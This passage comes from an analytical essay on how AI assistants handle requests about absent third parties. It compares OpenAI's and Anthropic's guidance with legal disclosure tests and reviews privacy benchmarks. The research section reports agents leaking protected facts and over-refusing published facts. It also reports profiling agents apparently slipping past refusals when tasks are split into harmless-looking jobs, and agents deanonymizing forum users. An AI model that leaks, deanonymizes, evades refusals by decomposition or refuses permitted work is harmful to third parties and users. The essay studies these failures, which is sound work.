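However, a requester's reason can also affect the first step, because contextual integrity considers the recipient's role. A homeowner who wants the contractor's address to recover a deposit is a creditor. If the model treats that role as part of the context, it might classify the address as not private from this user. Otherwise, it will withhold the address even if the homeowner has good evidence.

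OpenAI didn't specify which parts of the context count. In the mayor example, the decision depends on the type of phone number and the mayor's public role, not on anything about the user. In the Acme example, the user gives an honest purpose, but no business partnership could justify handing over people's credit card numbers, so the example doesn't show how much a good purpose would count in a closer case.

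OpenAI probably intended the narrower reading. Under the wider one, anyone could get an address by inventing a debt, and the model couldn't tell that the debt was invented. But under the narrower reading, a homeowner who has really lost money gets the same result as under FOIA, with no equivalent of the separate laws that let some American requesters get records for approved purposes.

### Asking users about their intentions

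In a section on illegal and harmful activity, OpenAI also said that when a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the model should usually assume good intentions and help. It said the model should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" in order to decide whether to refuse.

OpenAI's example is a question about the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter. The model should do the calculation, since mentioning a bomb doesn't show that the user plans to build one. Asking whether the user intends to build it would break the rule. If the user says they plan to build the bomb, the model should refuse to do the same calculation.

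The mayor example follows this rule, even though the model invites the user to explain the "purpose of your contact". The model has already refused to give the personal number, and it asks only so that it can suggest a suitable official channel. The user may not realize that no answer will change the refusal, because someone who is refused and then asked for a reason will naturally think that a good enough reason might work.

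The ban on screening questions is easy to defend when the model can't check the answers, because a dangerous user will lie and an honest one may resent the suspicion. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a related example in which someone wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and it is wrong for the model to first raise the need for an ethical justification.

Under these rules, a user who reveals a harmful plan loses help the model would otherwise have given, but even an excellent reason doesn't give a user access to private information. Under FOIA, a requester's purpose doesn't matter, while the British test can take both good and bad purposes into account.

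An admission of bad intent is more reliable than a respectable story, because people often lie to make their purposes sound better but rarely to make them sound worse. If the homeowner says, "I want to frighten him, so tell me where he's working today", the agent should believe it. This catches only careless people. Liam Youens, who bought Amy Boyer's work address from Docusearch, seems not to have told the company what he planned to do.

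An agent can still ask questions that help it give a less intrusive answer. If the homeowner asks where the contractor lives, the agent could ask whether they need to post him a letter, check his license or serve court papers. Each task requires different information, and perhaps none requires his home address. This is close to the British question of whether disclosure is necessary. Asking is useful even when the agent can't tell whether the user is lying, as long as the information it would give in response to each possible answer is safe to disclose.

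### Files the user already has

OpenAI treated material differently when the user supplied it. In its example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet with each person's name, class year and phone number. The model should make the spreadsheet rather than refuse.

OpenAI reasoned that reformatting content the user already has adds very little risk, and that many other tools could do it. It told the model to assume that the user has the right to share the file. The model could use only what was in the file, not fill in missing phone numbers or follow a link to find more information.

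The argument works for a single directory that already lists everyone's number, but it is weaker when the facts are scattered across the user's files. Suppose the homeowner uploads 40 screenshots about the contractor, including planning notices, race results and photographs of his van, and asks for a summary of the contractor's life. The homeowner already has every fact, but only the summary would show how they fit together. The US Supreme Court's 1989 concern about compiled records applies equally to facts from a user's folder.

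OpenAI applied the exception only to "limited requests" and told the model not to "create or infer missing parts" of forbidden content. These limits might apply to this case. Working out the contractor's street from a photograph seems to count as inferring a missing part. Putting his known activities in date order probably does not, but it might show someone when he is usually away from home.

The exception also covered information but not actions. A model allowed to make a spreadsheet from the alumni directory would not be allowed to message everyone in it just because the user supplied the numbers.

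### Private information that belongs to users and developers

OpenAI's instructions are more detailed for information that a user or developer has entrusted to the model. Before sending sensitive data to an outside service, the model should consider how sensitive the data is, whether the recipient is trustworthy, what else the service might do with it, and whether the user has agreed to share it. If the model is unsure about the data or the service, it should ask the user or avoid sending anything.

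In one example, a company wants to use an outside service to analyze its customer feedback, then publish a summary on a public blog. The model should remove identifying details, check how the service handles data, and show the company a draft before publishing. These steps protect both the company and its customers, who aren't part of the conversation.

The model should also avoid revealing confidential information by how it refuses. If a user asks whether its hidden instructions contain a particular word, the model should decline to answer even if the word isn't there. The US Justice Department does the same with requests about investigative files.

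The October 2025 privacy rule included no similar advice on refusing requests about other people. A model could follow the rule and still say, "I found an arrest record for the contractor, but I can't share it."

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI has revised the document since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do. A larger revision followed on October 29. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The company organized the new version around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and acting with care.

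Care is the value that most clearly extends to someone like the contractor. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms. But OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of its approach, and it chiefly means the intent of the people directing the model. An agent that faithfully follows the homeowner's intent could still treat the contractor badly, so his protection depends mostly on the other values.

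Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new text with an earlier version and finds the two similar in philosophy and practice, with fundamentally the same chain of command. However, OpenAI's description of what root rules are meant to prevent now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws".

Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad change. The objection has some merit, because a leaked phone number usually matters less than an injury, but a leaked home address can lead to physical harm. The privacy rule was also already at the root level in 2025, when OpenAI's list of reasons for root rules didn't mention privacy. The new description at least gives a clear reason for such a rule to be there.

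*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the revision also refers to contextual integrity by name. Information that belongs in a private answer to a user may be out of place in an email, a chat message or a shared document. For example, if a user has told the model that she is pregnant, it must not reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues.

In this example, the user is also the person the information is about, so the model serves her by protecting her secret and doesn't have to choose between her and anyone else. The homeowner's request is harder because the model would be giving the user information about the contractor. Applying the same principle there would mean disappointing the user to protect someone who will never know about it.

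That may be why readers can learn so little about difficult cases from the example. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do when the principles conflict. The Acme example from 2025 has the same weakness. An example in which the user asks for the contractor's address and provides a signed contract and proof of an unpaid refund would reveal much more about what OpenAI wants.

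KIberblick reports other new guidance on context that could matter for requests about third parties. Under this guidance, the model should not use information merely because it is available, and should distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. Suppose the homeowner wrote last week, "I could kill that contractor", and now asks for his address. The agent should notice the earlier message, and it has a good reason to withhold the address whether or not the homeowner meant it. But people say such things when work runs late, and the agent shouldn't record a figure of speech as a threat.

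Mowshowitz notes that the new text also prohibits models from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task. This rule is useful for agents that work in teams. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to look up a private address shouldn't ask another agent to do it and then report the result.

### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic calls its main document for its model, Claude, a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces the document as a detailed description of the values and behavior Anthropic wants from Claude, with its reasons, and says it directly shapes Claude through training.

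The constitution lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh when a request might do harm. Under it, Claude should also consider the interests of people other than its "principals", meaning Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and its users. The contractor is not a principal, so Claude doesn't act on his behalf, but it should still care what happens to him.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. In legal drafting terms, OpenAI's privacy text is closer to a rule and Anthropic's to a standard.

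A model that weighs values can consider the missing deposit even without an exception for creditors. It might help the homeowner serve court papers at the contractor's business address, or even disclose his home address if the evidence was strong and nothing suggested danger. But the homeowner can't predict what it will do, and an outsider would struggle to say whether its decision was a mistake.

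OpenAI defends written rules on similar grounds. A model rarely knows the user's full situation, what the user will do with an answer, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. Specific rules make its behavior more predictable and give people something definite to debate. OpenAI adds that greater intelligence won't remove the need for rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to weigh competing values.

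This is a strong argument for publishing the trade-offs, but that doesn't require a flat ban. A developer could publish a balancing test with worked examples, as the British regulator has done. OpenAI's rule also relies on judgment, because the model has to decide what is private, and much of the disagreement is about that decision. In practice, OpenAI's model stops weighing interests once it has classified something as private, while Claude can continue.

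### The October 2025 rule beside the legal tests

The table compares OpenAI's 2025 rule with FOIA and the British legitimate interests test.

| Issue | FOIA privacy exemptions | British legitimate interests test | OpenAI's October 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A balance, with a flat rule for rap sheets | Three steps, ending in a balance | Judgment about what is private, then a flat ban |
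| Requester's purpose | Mostly ignored | Counts, if the official knows it | A good purpose gives no exception; a harmful one can cause a refusal |
| Public figures | Somewhat less privacy for senior officials | Senior officials must expect more scrutiny | Generally public, low-risk information allowed |
| Compiling | A compiled record can be more private than its entries | Collecting and combining data need justification | No general test; one example rejects a plan to trace a company's staff |
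| Public interest | Only what shows how government works | Public and private interests both count | Not mentioned in the privacy rule |

The last row matters most for journalists and campaigners. Suppose a reporter asks an agent whether the contractor who won a large city contract is married to the city official who awarded it. A British official could weigh the public interest in that marriage, and FOIA was written partly to expose such dealings. OpenAI's allowance for public figures might cover the city official, but the contractor is a private citizen, and the 2025 rule didn't instruct the model to consider why the public might need to know. A sensible model could decide that the marriage isn't private in this context, but it would have to read a public interest test into the word "context".

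### Why assistants depart from these texts

An assistant may not follow its developer's published rules. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick found the same admission in the October 2026 version. Anthropic warns that Claude's answers may not always match its constitution.

OpenAI explained the gap in March 2026. It usually writes the document to describe behavior up to three months ahead, so a model may not yet have been trained on a new rule. Training can accidentally teach the wrong behavior and can't cover every situation users create. A model can also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and behave badly when the situation changes.

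The last problem could produce either error, even in a model that answers the Acme example correctly. A model that sees many refusals involving phone numbers might learn to refuse whenever a phone number appears, and then withhold the number on a plumber's own website. Another might learn that requests for Social Security numbers are dangerous but miss the danger in a polite request for someone's daily routine.

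OpenAI's examples make some failures easy to classify. Giving out a private citizen's personal phone number is over-disclosure, even if the number was on an obscure web page. Refusing to give a mayor's published office number is over-refusal, which OpenAI explicitly counts as a violation. An assistant that gives out a stranger's number, thinking it belongs to a shop, has made a different kind of error. It wasn't asked for private information and may not have recognized any, so a stricter privacy rule wouldn't help much, but checking the number against a source might.

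Companies also have controls outside the model. OpenAI says its usage policies and monitoring deal with some misuse that a model can't recognize, especially when the harm depends on what someone does with an answer later. For example, monitoring could pick up repeated questions about one person that each look harmless, although the developer would have to watch its users' conversations.

With its March 2026 article, OpenAI published test scenarios that check its models against the whole document. The company says the results show broad improvement over time, and that a small part of the apparent gain comes from testing older models against newer rules. The tests try to cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a few examples each, so a model could score well overall and still make mistakes in privacy cases where one changed detail, such as a missing deposit, should change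 the answer.

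## Experiments on whether models can judge when to share

Outside researchers have begun to measure how discreet models are. They usually give an agent a task and access to someone's details, then count the details it passes to people who shouldn't have them. Most of these experiments are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, and many use contextual integrity to define a leak.

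### One user asks about another

*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the homeowner's request. The researchers built 40 conversations, each between two invented people who share a virtual room with an AI agent. Each person had a profile of eight facts, four of which came up in the conversation. In 120 places, one person asked the agent about the other, for example what Robin liked to do in her free time. The researchers counted a disclosure whenever the answer included a fact that appeared only in the other person's profile.

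When the agent could see only the asker's profile, a Qwen model disclosed such a fact in 3.3 percent of answers and a Mistral model in 1.4 percent, no more than when they guessed without any profiles. With both profiles visible, the rates rose to 45.3 and 25.9 percent. Many of the facts were minor, such as a taste for spicy food. Nobody had told the agents to keep the profiles private, so the figures measure the models' default behavior rather than how often they disobey instructions.

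The second profile also made the agents more useful. Qwen answered questions about one person with the other person's habits 29.8 percent of the time without the second profile and 6.5 percent of the time with it.

The researchers then gave Qwen one of two privacy instructions. The table shows how often Qwen disclosed a fact the person had never mentioned, and how often it answered a question about something the person had already said aloud.

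| Instruction | Disclosed an unmentioned fact | Answered about a mentioned fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Use only what people have said aloud | 24.4% | 61.5% |
| Profiles are confidential; say you don't know if the person hasn't said it | 8.8% | 20.5% |

The strict instruction prevented most of the over-disclosure, but the agent also stopped answering most questions about facts everyone in the room had heard. The milder instruction seems the better tradeoff, although it still let through about half of the disclosures. Al-Ratrout and colleagues tested the instructions on only one model, with about 40 questions about mentioned facts. They chose models small enough to run on a single graphics card, and a stronger model might follow the strict instruction more precisely.

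Robin was also in the room. She could hear the agent's answer and correct it, which the contractor can't do.

### Disclosures that even a relaxed reviewer rejects

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate improper disclosures from harmless ones in a benchmark called AgentCIScope. Its agents do office tasks, such as writing an email based on other emails and documents. A fact counts as protected only if three reviewers, all played by a language model, agree that the recipient shouldn't get it. One reviewer distrusts organizations and wants them to share as little as possible, another accepts whatever the task requires, and the third is relaxed about nearly everything. The model gave three judgments in each role.

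In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to update a hiring manager on some job applicants. One applicant's file mentions a misdemeanor from 2017, and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra put it in the email. Even the relaxed reviewer had called the misdemeanor "plainly none of" the manager's business. But the test version of the request asked for "candidate-specific context that affects where someone stands", and a pending background check arguably does, so a conscientious human assistant might have made the same mistake.

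The researchers ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, leaked at least one protected fact in 32.5 percent of tasks. The worst, which used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so in 94.4 percent. All 12 completed at least 93 percent of the tasks, so an agent can be very good at completing tasks and still leak protected facts. The software around the model also mattered. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6 percent of tasks when it ran in a different program. When the researchers ran each task five times, the share of tasks with a leak in at least one run was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than in a single run.

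These rates exaggerate how often agents leak in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. This may also have inflated GPT-6 Astra's rate a little more than the others', if models from the same company share weaknesses. The differences between kinds of information are more informative. On average, agents leaked 17.1 percent of the credit card details and 29.4 percent of the Social Security numbers, but 76.5 percent of the travel bookings and 84.7 percent of the personal preferences. They seem to recognize facts that look private in any setting but miss those that are private only because of who is asking. Such an agent might protect the contractor's Social Security number but reveal when his house is empty.

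A human checker agreed with 94.3 percent of the protected labels in a sample. The few disagreements concerned harder questions, such as whether a bank manager should know what a withdrawal is for. Guo, Chen and colleagues required unanimity, which removed most such questions before testing began. That makes a leak easier to recognize, but the benchmark therefore provides little evidence about close cases like those that divided the American appeals courts.

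### Leaving the judgment to the model

Telling a model to be careful may not be enough. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) had the agent follow a procedure before acting. The agent first rates how sensitive each piece of information is, whom it concerns and why somebody recorded it. It then considers what each recipient already knows and could work out from the message. Finally, it goes ahead, revises the plan, refuses or asks the user. The second step addresses the problem in Gavison's story about the priest. In one early trial, a meeting agenda that mentioned "remediation actions" revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review.

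The experiment tested six models on 986 sequences of four to eight office tasks. Each sensitive fact had a list, hidden from the agent, of people allowed to know it. The table shows the share of sequences with no leaks and the agent's average score on the tasks, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | No leaks, ordinary agent | No leaks, with PrivacyFlow | Task score, ordinary agent | Task score, with PrivacyFlow |
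|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Every model leaked much less private information, but task performance fell by different amounts. It fell only slightly for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For GPT-5.4, it fell so much that the share of sequences with no leak and every task fully completed dropped from 26.8 to 19.2 percent.

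Much of the loss in usefulness came without any gain in privacy. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 240 tasks with the procedure that it had done properly without it, and in 201 of those it leaked nothing either way. Usually it had sent a message that left out something the recipient needed. So part of the apparent conflict between privacy and usefulness comes from poor planning, which better models may fix. The model also took about four times as long with the procedure.

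For comparison, the researchers gave three of the models a plain instruction to preserve privacy. It changed the share of individual tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash got slightly worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became as unhelpful as it was under the full procedure, with no gain in privacy. Instructions worked much better in the virtual room, probably because those instructions specified exactly which facts the agent could use. A plain instruction to preserve privacy leaves the model to decide what is private, which seems to be the difficult part.

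Asking the user improved the results further. In 98.2 percent of sequences, GPT-5.4 did at least half the work without any improper disclosures, if approved disclosures count as proper. But it asked for approval in 89.4 percent of tasks, and the "user" was another model that approved nearly everything. Asking the user wouldn't protect the contractor either, because the homeowner would readily approve the release of the contractor's address.

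### Enforcing limits outside the model

PrivacyFlow's code doesn't force an agent to follow the plan it has approved. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) instead puts an ordinary computer program between the assistant and the records. The program checks the requester's role, their relationship to the subject, and a label on each document that lists who may see it. It then gives the assistant only what the requester may see. Because the program never reads the wording of the request, a persuasive story can't change the result.

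The researchers invented a clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, and tested every pairing of person and document. The program followed the written policy in all 2,520 cases, as expected, since it only applies the policy. The more interesting question was whether a model could write the labels.

Depending on the model, models put 78 to 86 percent of documents in the right sensitivity class, but reproduced the exact list of permitted roles for only 23 to 80 percent. Using the models' labels, the program wrongly allowed between 9 and 64 of the 2,261 requests it should have refused, and wrongly refused between 26 and 100 of the 259 it should have allowed. GPT-5.4's labels led to the fewest wrongful disclosures but the most wrongful refusals, nearly two in five legitimate requests.

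The models were also inconsistent. When each model labeled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed from one attempt to another. A single annotator wrote the correct labels, and a different one might have drawn up some of the lists differently, but that can't explain why a model's own labels varied between attempts.

The clinic and office tasks are too different to compare the two approaches directly. PrivacyFlow becomes less useful when the model plans badly, while a program like this one becomes less useful when whoever wrote the policy didn't foresee a good reason for access. For example, the homeowner's missing deposit would make no difference unless somebody had recorded the homeowner as a creditor. A clinic can keep such records because it knows its staff and patients. A public assistant searching the web has neither verified users nor labeled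 pages, so the approach suits a company's own files much better than a search for a stranger.

Thornton and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to a FOIA officer's job. They gave models 214 disclosures from court cases under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and asked whether the law permitted each one, prohibited it or didn't apply. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the courts 87.8 percent of the time, but it judged 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures to be permitted. Tests of models on FOIA exemptions should therefore report over-disclosure and over-refusal separately, because a high rate of agreement can hide poor performance on the rarer kind of case.

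### How far people agree with each other

A benchmark needs correct answers, and people may not agree on them. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed 169 American adults situations in which someone passes on private information, and had them accept or reject each of nine versions of the message. In one situation, a person tells a mutual friend how a survivor of domestic violence is doing. The vaguest version said that a friend was settling into a healthier routine. The most specific named Emily, the park where she jogs every morning, and the support group she had joined.

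Some participants imagined sending the message, some receiving it, and some being the person it described. In half the conditions, an AI agent sent the message. Even when two participants had the same situation, role and kind of sender, they agreed on only 59 percent of the versions on average, compared with the 50 percent expected if both answered at random.

Participants' answers raise a problem for the benchmarks, because all the situations came from PrivacyLens, a collection that other researchers had built from supposed privacy violations. Yet participants rejected all nine versions only 13 percent of the time and accepted all nine 15 percent of the time. AgentCIScope takes some of its cases from the same collection, so its unanimous AI reviewers seem to agree more readily than real people do.

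People were more consistent about names. When the information concerned someone other than the sender, the researchers estimated that about 72 percent would accept a version that didn't identify the person, while 15 to 25 percent would accept a fully identified version, depending on how much privacy the participant generally wanted. Adding detail mattered less than identifying the person. Participants were also warier of names when an AI agent was sending the message.

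People who imagined being the subject were no stricter overall than people who imagined being the sender, although the researchers had expected role to matter. This may be because it is hard to feel exposed by an invented secret.

Leaving out the name doesn't help the homeowner, who asked about a particular man. Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people on whether looking up public information about someone invades their privacy, and the answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". Respondents rated a profile that combined several sources as more invasive than facts inferred from a single source, which fits the Supreme Court's reasoning about rap sheets.

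With this much disagreement, a developer can't claim to have found the correct answer for every request, but it can still choose an answer and apply it consistently.

### Whether models follow their developers' rules

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured that kind of consistency in *SpecEval*. They took 118 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google documents describing how their models should behave, and had a model write 20 test questions for each statement. In the main comparison, a company's model answered the questions and the same company's model graded the answers, which should be about the easiest test a company could face.

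Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed its developer's rules in 84 percent of answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 74 percent and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 64 percent. The "compliance gaps of up to 20%" in the paper's summary are the differences between these rates. The models failed to follow their own developers' rules in 16 to 36 percent of answers.

The researchers chose questions likely to produce both good and bad answers, so ordinary users would probably see fewer failures than the researchers did. Google's rules came from a 2022 project on a chatbot called Sparrow, and Google may never have trained Gemini to follow them. The scores also cover all kinds of behavior, so a company could score higher or lower on privacy alone.

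All the models are now old, but newer ones don't necessarily do better on such tests. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules less closely than the earlier GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's own tests did show improvement, but OpenAI also trained the models.

Vague rules also make grading unreliable. Ahmed and colleagues found that graders could easily check a rule about keeping refusals short, but they failed some answers because of the wording of a rule about preventing imminent harm, even though the researchers thought those answers kept to its spirit. A rule under which privacy "depends in part on context" would probably cause more grading problems.

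### Whether scattered facts still protect anyone

An agent's discretion matters more if the agent can find things that a user couldn't easily find alone. Chen and colleagues gave a profiling program the names and workplaces of 30 computer science researchers who had agreed to take part. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program found an average of 96 facts about each person at a cost of less than $3, while human experts found an average of 15. About 93 percent of the program's facts were correct, so a typical profile contained six or seven false ones, while the human experts made no mistakes.

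Refusals offered little protection. Some models declined when they had no access to the web, but none of the ten setups that only added a search tool refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request in its "deep research" mode, which produces long reports, but only 3.3 percent of requests inside the researchers' program, perhaps because the program split the work into smaller jobs that each looked harmless. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may refuse more often.

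Lermen and Carlini (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, report that an agent identified anonymous users of the forum Hacker News from their posts with few errors, doing work that would take a human investigator hours. They conclude that the practical obscurity protecting such users "no longer holds".

That is probably too sweeping. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched for the people behind all 1,250 anonymous interviews in a set Anthropic had published, and could verify a match for only 43. To measure success, they then wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose names they knew. The best models named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of them. High-confidence guesses from the six strongest setups were right 89 to 97 percent of the time, so a user could ignore the less confident ones. But the artificial interviews described people who had introduced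 themselves on Reddit and linked to their own websites, which makes them much easier to find than most people.

A contractor with a business website and a few news stories about him probably has little obscurity left. His brother, who has never posted anything under his own name, may still have much of his. The researchers studied people with large public records, so they can't say how many people are like the brother.

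Wen and Li also tested an instruction not to identify anyone, on 143 interviews that at least one setup had already solved. Average accuracy fell from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. However, in 37 percent of the answers that withheld a name, the agent had come across it while searching, and in 58 percent it still described the person in some detail. One such answer withheld a scientist's name but gave the scientist's field, two employers and an unusual type of post. An agent that withheld the contractor's address but mentioned the school opposite his house would make the same mistake.

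*PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark of 1,182 cases, examines what agents acquire as well as what they reveal. Checking only the final answer would miss the agent's searches, and a developer that keeps logs may be storing what the agent found.

### The request that benchmarks leave out

In most of the office benchmarks, the user already has the information and the agent's mistake is to send it to somebody else. The homeowner doesn't have the information, and the agent must decide whether to provide it. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) show how easily this second kind of request can be left out of a benchmark. They started from PrivacyLens, which includes many situations involving other people's information, and rewrote those so that the agent would be protecting the user's own secrets.

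Their results still suggest that vague answers are risky in lookups, because they invite further questions. After two follow-ups, another model could guess the exact secret more often, by an average of 11.8 percentage points. An agent that tells the homeowner there is "something in his past" should expect the same. The best method in their tests was to replace the secret with a believable false explanation. That may be tolerable when a user wants to hide a job interview from a boss, but here the agent would be lying to its own user about the contractor.

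Over-refusal gets less attention, but *ToolSmith* (2026), a paper about building better search agents, provides some evidence. GPT-5 declined to identify people in photographs or give a researcher's employer, even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. It therefore scored below a far smaller model on some tests. The grading counted every refusal as an error, though refusing to name a private person in a photograph might well be right. The profiling experiments have the opposite bias because they count every correct answer as a harm.

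None of these experiments varies how good the requester's reason is for asking about an absent person. A benchmark that did would need some requests the agent should answer, such as the reporter's question about the city official's marriage, and some it should refuse, such as the same question about two people with no public role. An agent that answered both questions or refused both would fail, however well it scored on keeping secrets.

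## Writing the legal tests as instructions to a model

If a model should answer the reporter's question about a city official's marriage but refuse the same question about two private people, it needs instructions for telling the two requests apart. Legislators and judges have written several sets of instructions for this kind of problem, though they wrote them for officials and companies to follow. The table compares four of them.

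| Question | FOIA privacy exemptions | British legitimate interests test | European de-referencing | American permitted-purpose laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the requester's purpose count? | No, only what the public would learn | Yes, even a private purpose | The search engine doesn't know it | It decides the matter, and must be on a list |
| Who must prove what? | The agency justifies withholding; a requester who alleges misconduct needs evidence | No presumption of release; the interest in disclosure must outweigh privacy | The subject gives personal grounds; the search engine needs compelling ones to keep the link | The requester states or certifies a purpose; a credit bureau makes reasonable checks |
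| Case by case or by category? | Case by case, but by category for rap sheets | Case by case, with a nearly flat rule for criminal records | Case by case, with privacy normally winning | By category, in advance |
| Does compiling matter? | Yes, a summary can be private when its entries are public | Yes, combining data needs its own justification | Yes, the overview from a name search is the main reason for the right | Only in that credit reports have their own statute |
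| Is partial release possible? | Yes, the agency releases what it can separate | Yes, the least intrusive answer comes first | Yes, the page stays online and appears in other searches | Yes, fewer users can get the most sensitive details |
| Who can challenge the decision? | The requester | The requester | The subject; a publisher can ask Google to reconsider | The subject can sue over misuse |

India's amended law doesn't fit neatly in any column, because it combines a flat exemption with a public interest override.

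The four regimes differ most in how they treat the requester's purpose, and each approach suits what the information holder can find out. Congress could make purpose decisive because it could also punish people who lied about it, while Google ignores purpose because it never learns it. An agent is closest to the British official, who may hear a purpose but rarely investigates it. The regimes are much closer on compiling information and releasing only part of it, so their rules on those seem the safest to borrow.

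### A draft clause

OpenAI describes three kinds of guidance in its specification: hard rules that users and developers can't override, defaults that they can, and rubrics, which list what to consider in gray areas. The draft below uses all three. It applies when a user asks about an identifiable person other than the user.

1. Never give out identity numbers, account details or passwords.
2. Don't give out a home address, personal phone number, current whereabouts or daily routine. The only exception is for a user whose identity and purpose the developer has verified outside the conversation.
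3. If the person has no public role, leave out arrests and charges that ended without a conviction.
4. By default, answer questions about how someone does a public job or runs a business that serves customers. This includes licenses, official rulings and contact details that the person publishes for that work.
5. Treat a collection of facts as more private than each fact alone. Gather only what the task needs, and count what you have already told this user.
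6. Before refusing, look for a smaller answer that serves the same purpose, such as a yes or no, a business address, a total, a list without names or an official channel.
7. Use the stated purpose to decide what is relevant, but never to override lines 1 to 3. If the user shows an intention to harm or frighten the person, give nothing that would help.
8. Otherwise, weigh the value of the fact to the user or the public against the harm to the person and their household. Consider how serious and reversible the harm is, how old the fact is, whether the person is a child or vulnerable, and whether a simple search on the name already shows it. If the two sides are about equal, withhold.
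9. Give a source for every serious claim, put the outcome of a case before the accusation, and leave out anything that may concern a namesake.
10. When you withhold something, use the same words whether or not you found it.

Most of these instructions come from the cases. The line on dropped charges follows the phone-tracking decisions, the rule favoring privacy when the interests are equally balanced follows the British guidance, and the last line copies the Justice Department's refusal to confirm or deny that it has a file. The exception in line 2 is a small permitted-purpose rule. In OpenAI's hierarchy, line 1 could be a root-level instruction, but line 2 would have to be at the system level to allow its exception.

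OpenAI judges a rule by whether one reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt and another can clearly tell whether that answer is acceptable. Lines 1 to 3 should pass this test, but line 8 will often fail it.

### Six requests

The homeowner asks whether the contractor has ever been arrested and where he lives. Line 2 rules out the home address, and line 6 directs the agent to his business address and license number instead. Suppose the search turns up a licensing board's ruling that he abandoned a job last year, an assault charge that prosecutors dropped, and a conviction at 19 for damaging a bus shelter. The ruling concerns his business, so the agent reports it under line 4 and gives the source. Under line 3, it leaves out the dropped charge. It weighs the conviction under line 8 and leaves that out too, because it is old and has no bearing on his kitchen work. The agent also says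 that it doesn't report arrests without convictions, which it would say even if it had found none.

This is a bad result if police have arrested the contractor three times for assaulting customers in their homes, and each case ended when the customer withdrew. A friend who knew about the arrests would warn the homeowner. An exception for repeated, similar arrests would help here, but it would also hurt an innocent man whom the police keep arresting.

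Next, a user asks for an ex-partner's address "to serve court papers". Line 2 covers home addresses, the developer hasn't verified the user, and under line 7 the purpose can't change that, so the agent withholds the address without having to decide whether the story is true. It can explain how to hire a process server (someone who delivers court papers for a fee) or how to ask the court for another way to deliver them. The agent could give the address to a law firm the developer had verified.

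The refusal is hardest on people with a good case and little money. A woman seeking a court order against a violent former partner may need his address, and the agent turns her away under a rule meant to protect people in her position. The rule still seems right, because former partners are an obvious group of dangerous requesters, and the person they are looking for may have moved to get away from them.

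The agent can settle the request for a scientist's email address in one step. She publishes it on her university's website for her work, so the agent gives it under line 4 and cites the page. But suppose a thousand angry readers of a news story ask for it on the same afternoon. Each request would look innocent, and line 5 counts only what the agent has told one user, so the agent would help fill her inbox with abuse. Rewording the instructions wouldn't fix this, because the model sees only one conversation at a time.

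The agent may not share a mayor's private phone number, even though she holds public office, because line 2 has no exception for officials. It gives the user her office number instead, as in OpenAI's example. Suppose she has been arranging city contracts on her private phone, and a reporter with a builder's call log asks whether one of the numbers is hers. A yes or no, which usually reveals less than a full answer, would reveal just as much here because the reporter already has the digits. The public interest in the answer is strong, but line 2 doesn't let the agent consider it. The developer could let the agent confirm an official's number against a document that the user supplies, though a stalker could then use the agent to confirm a guess.

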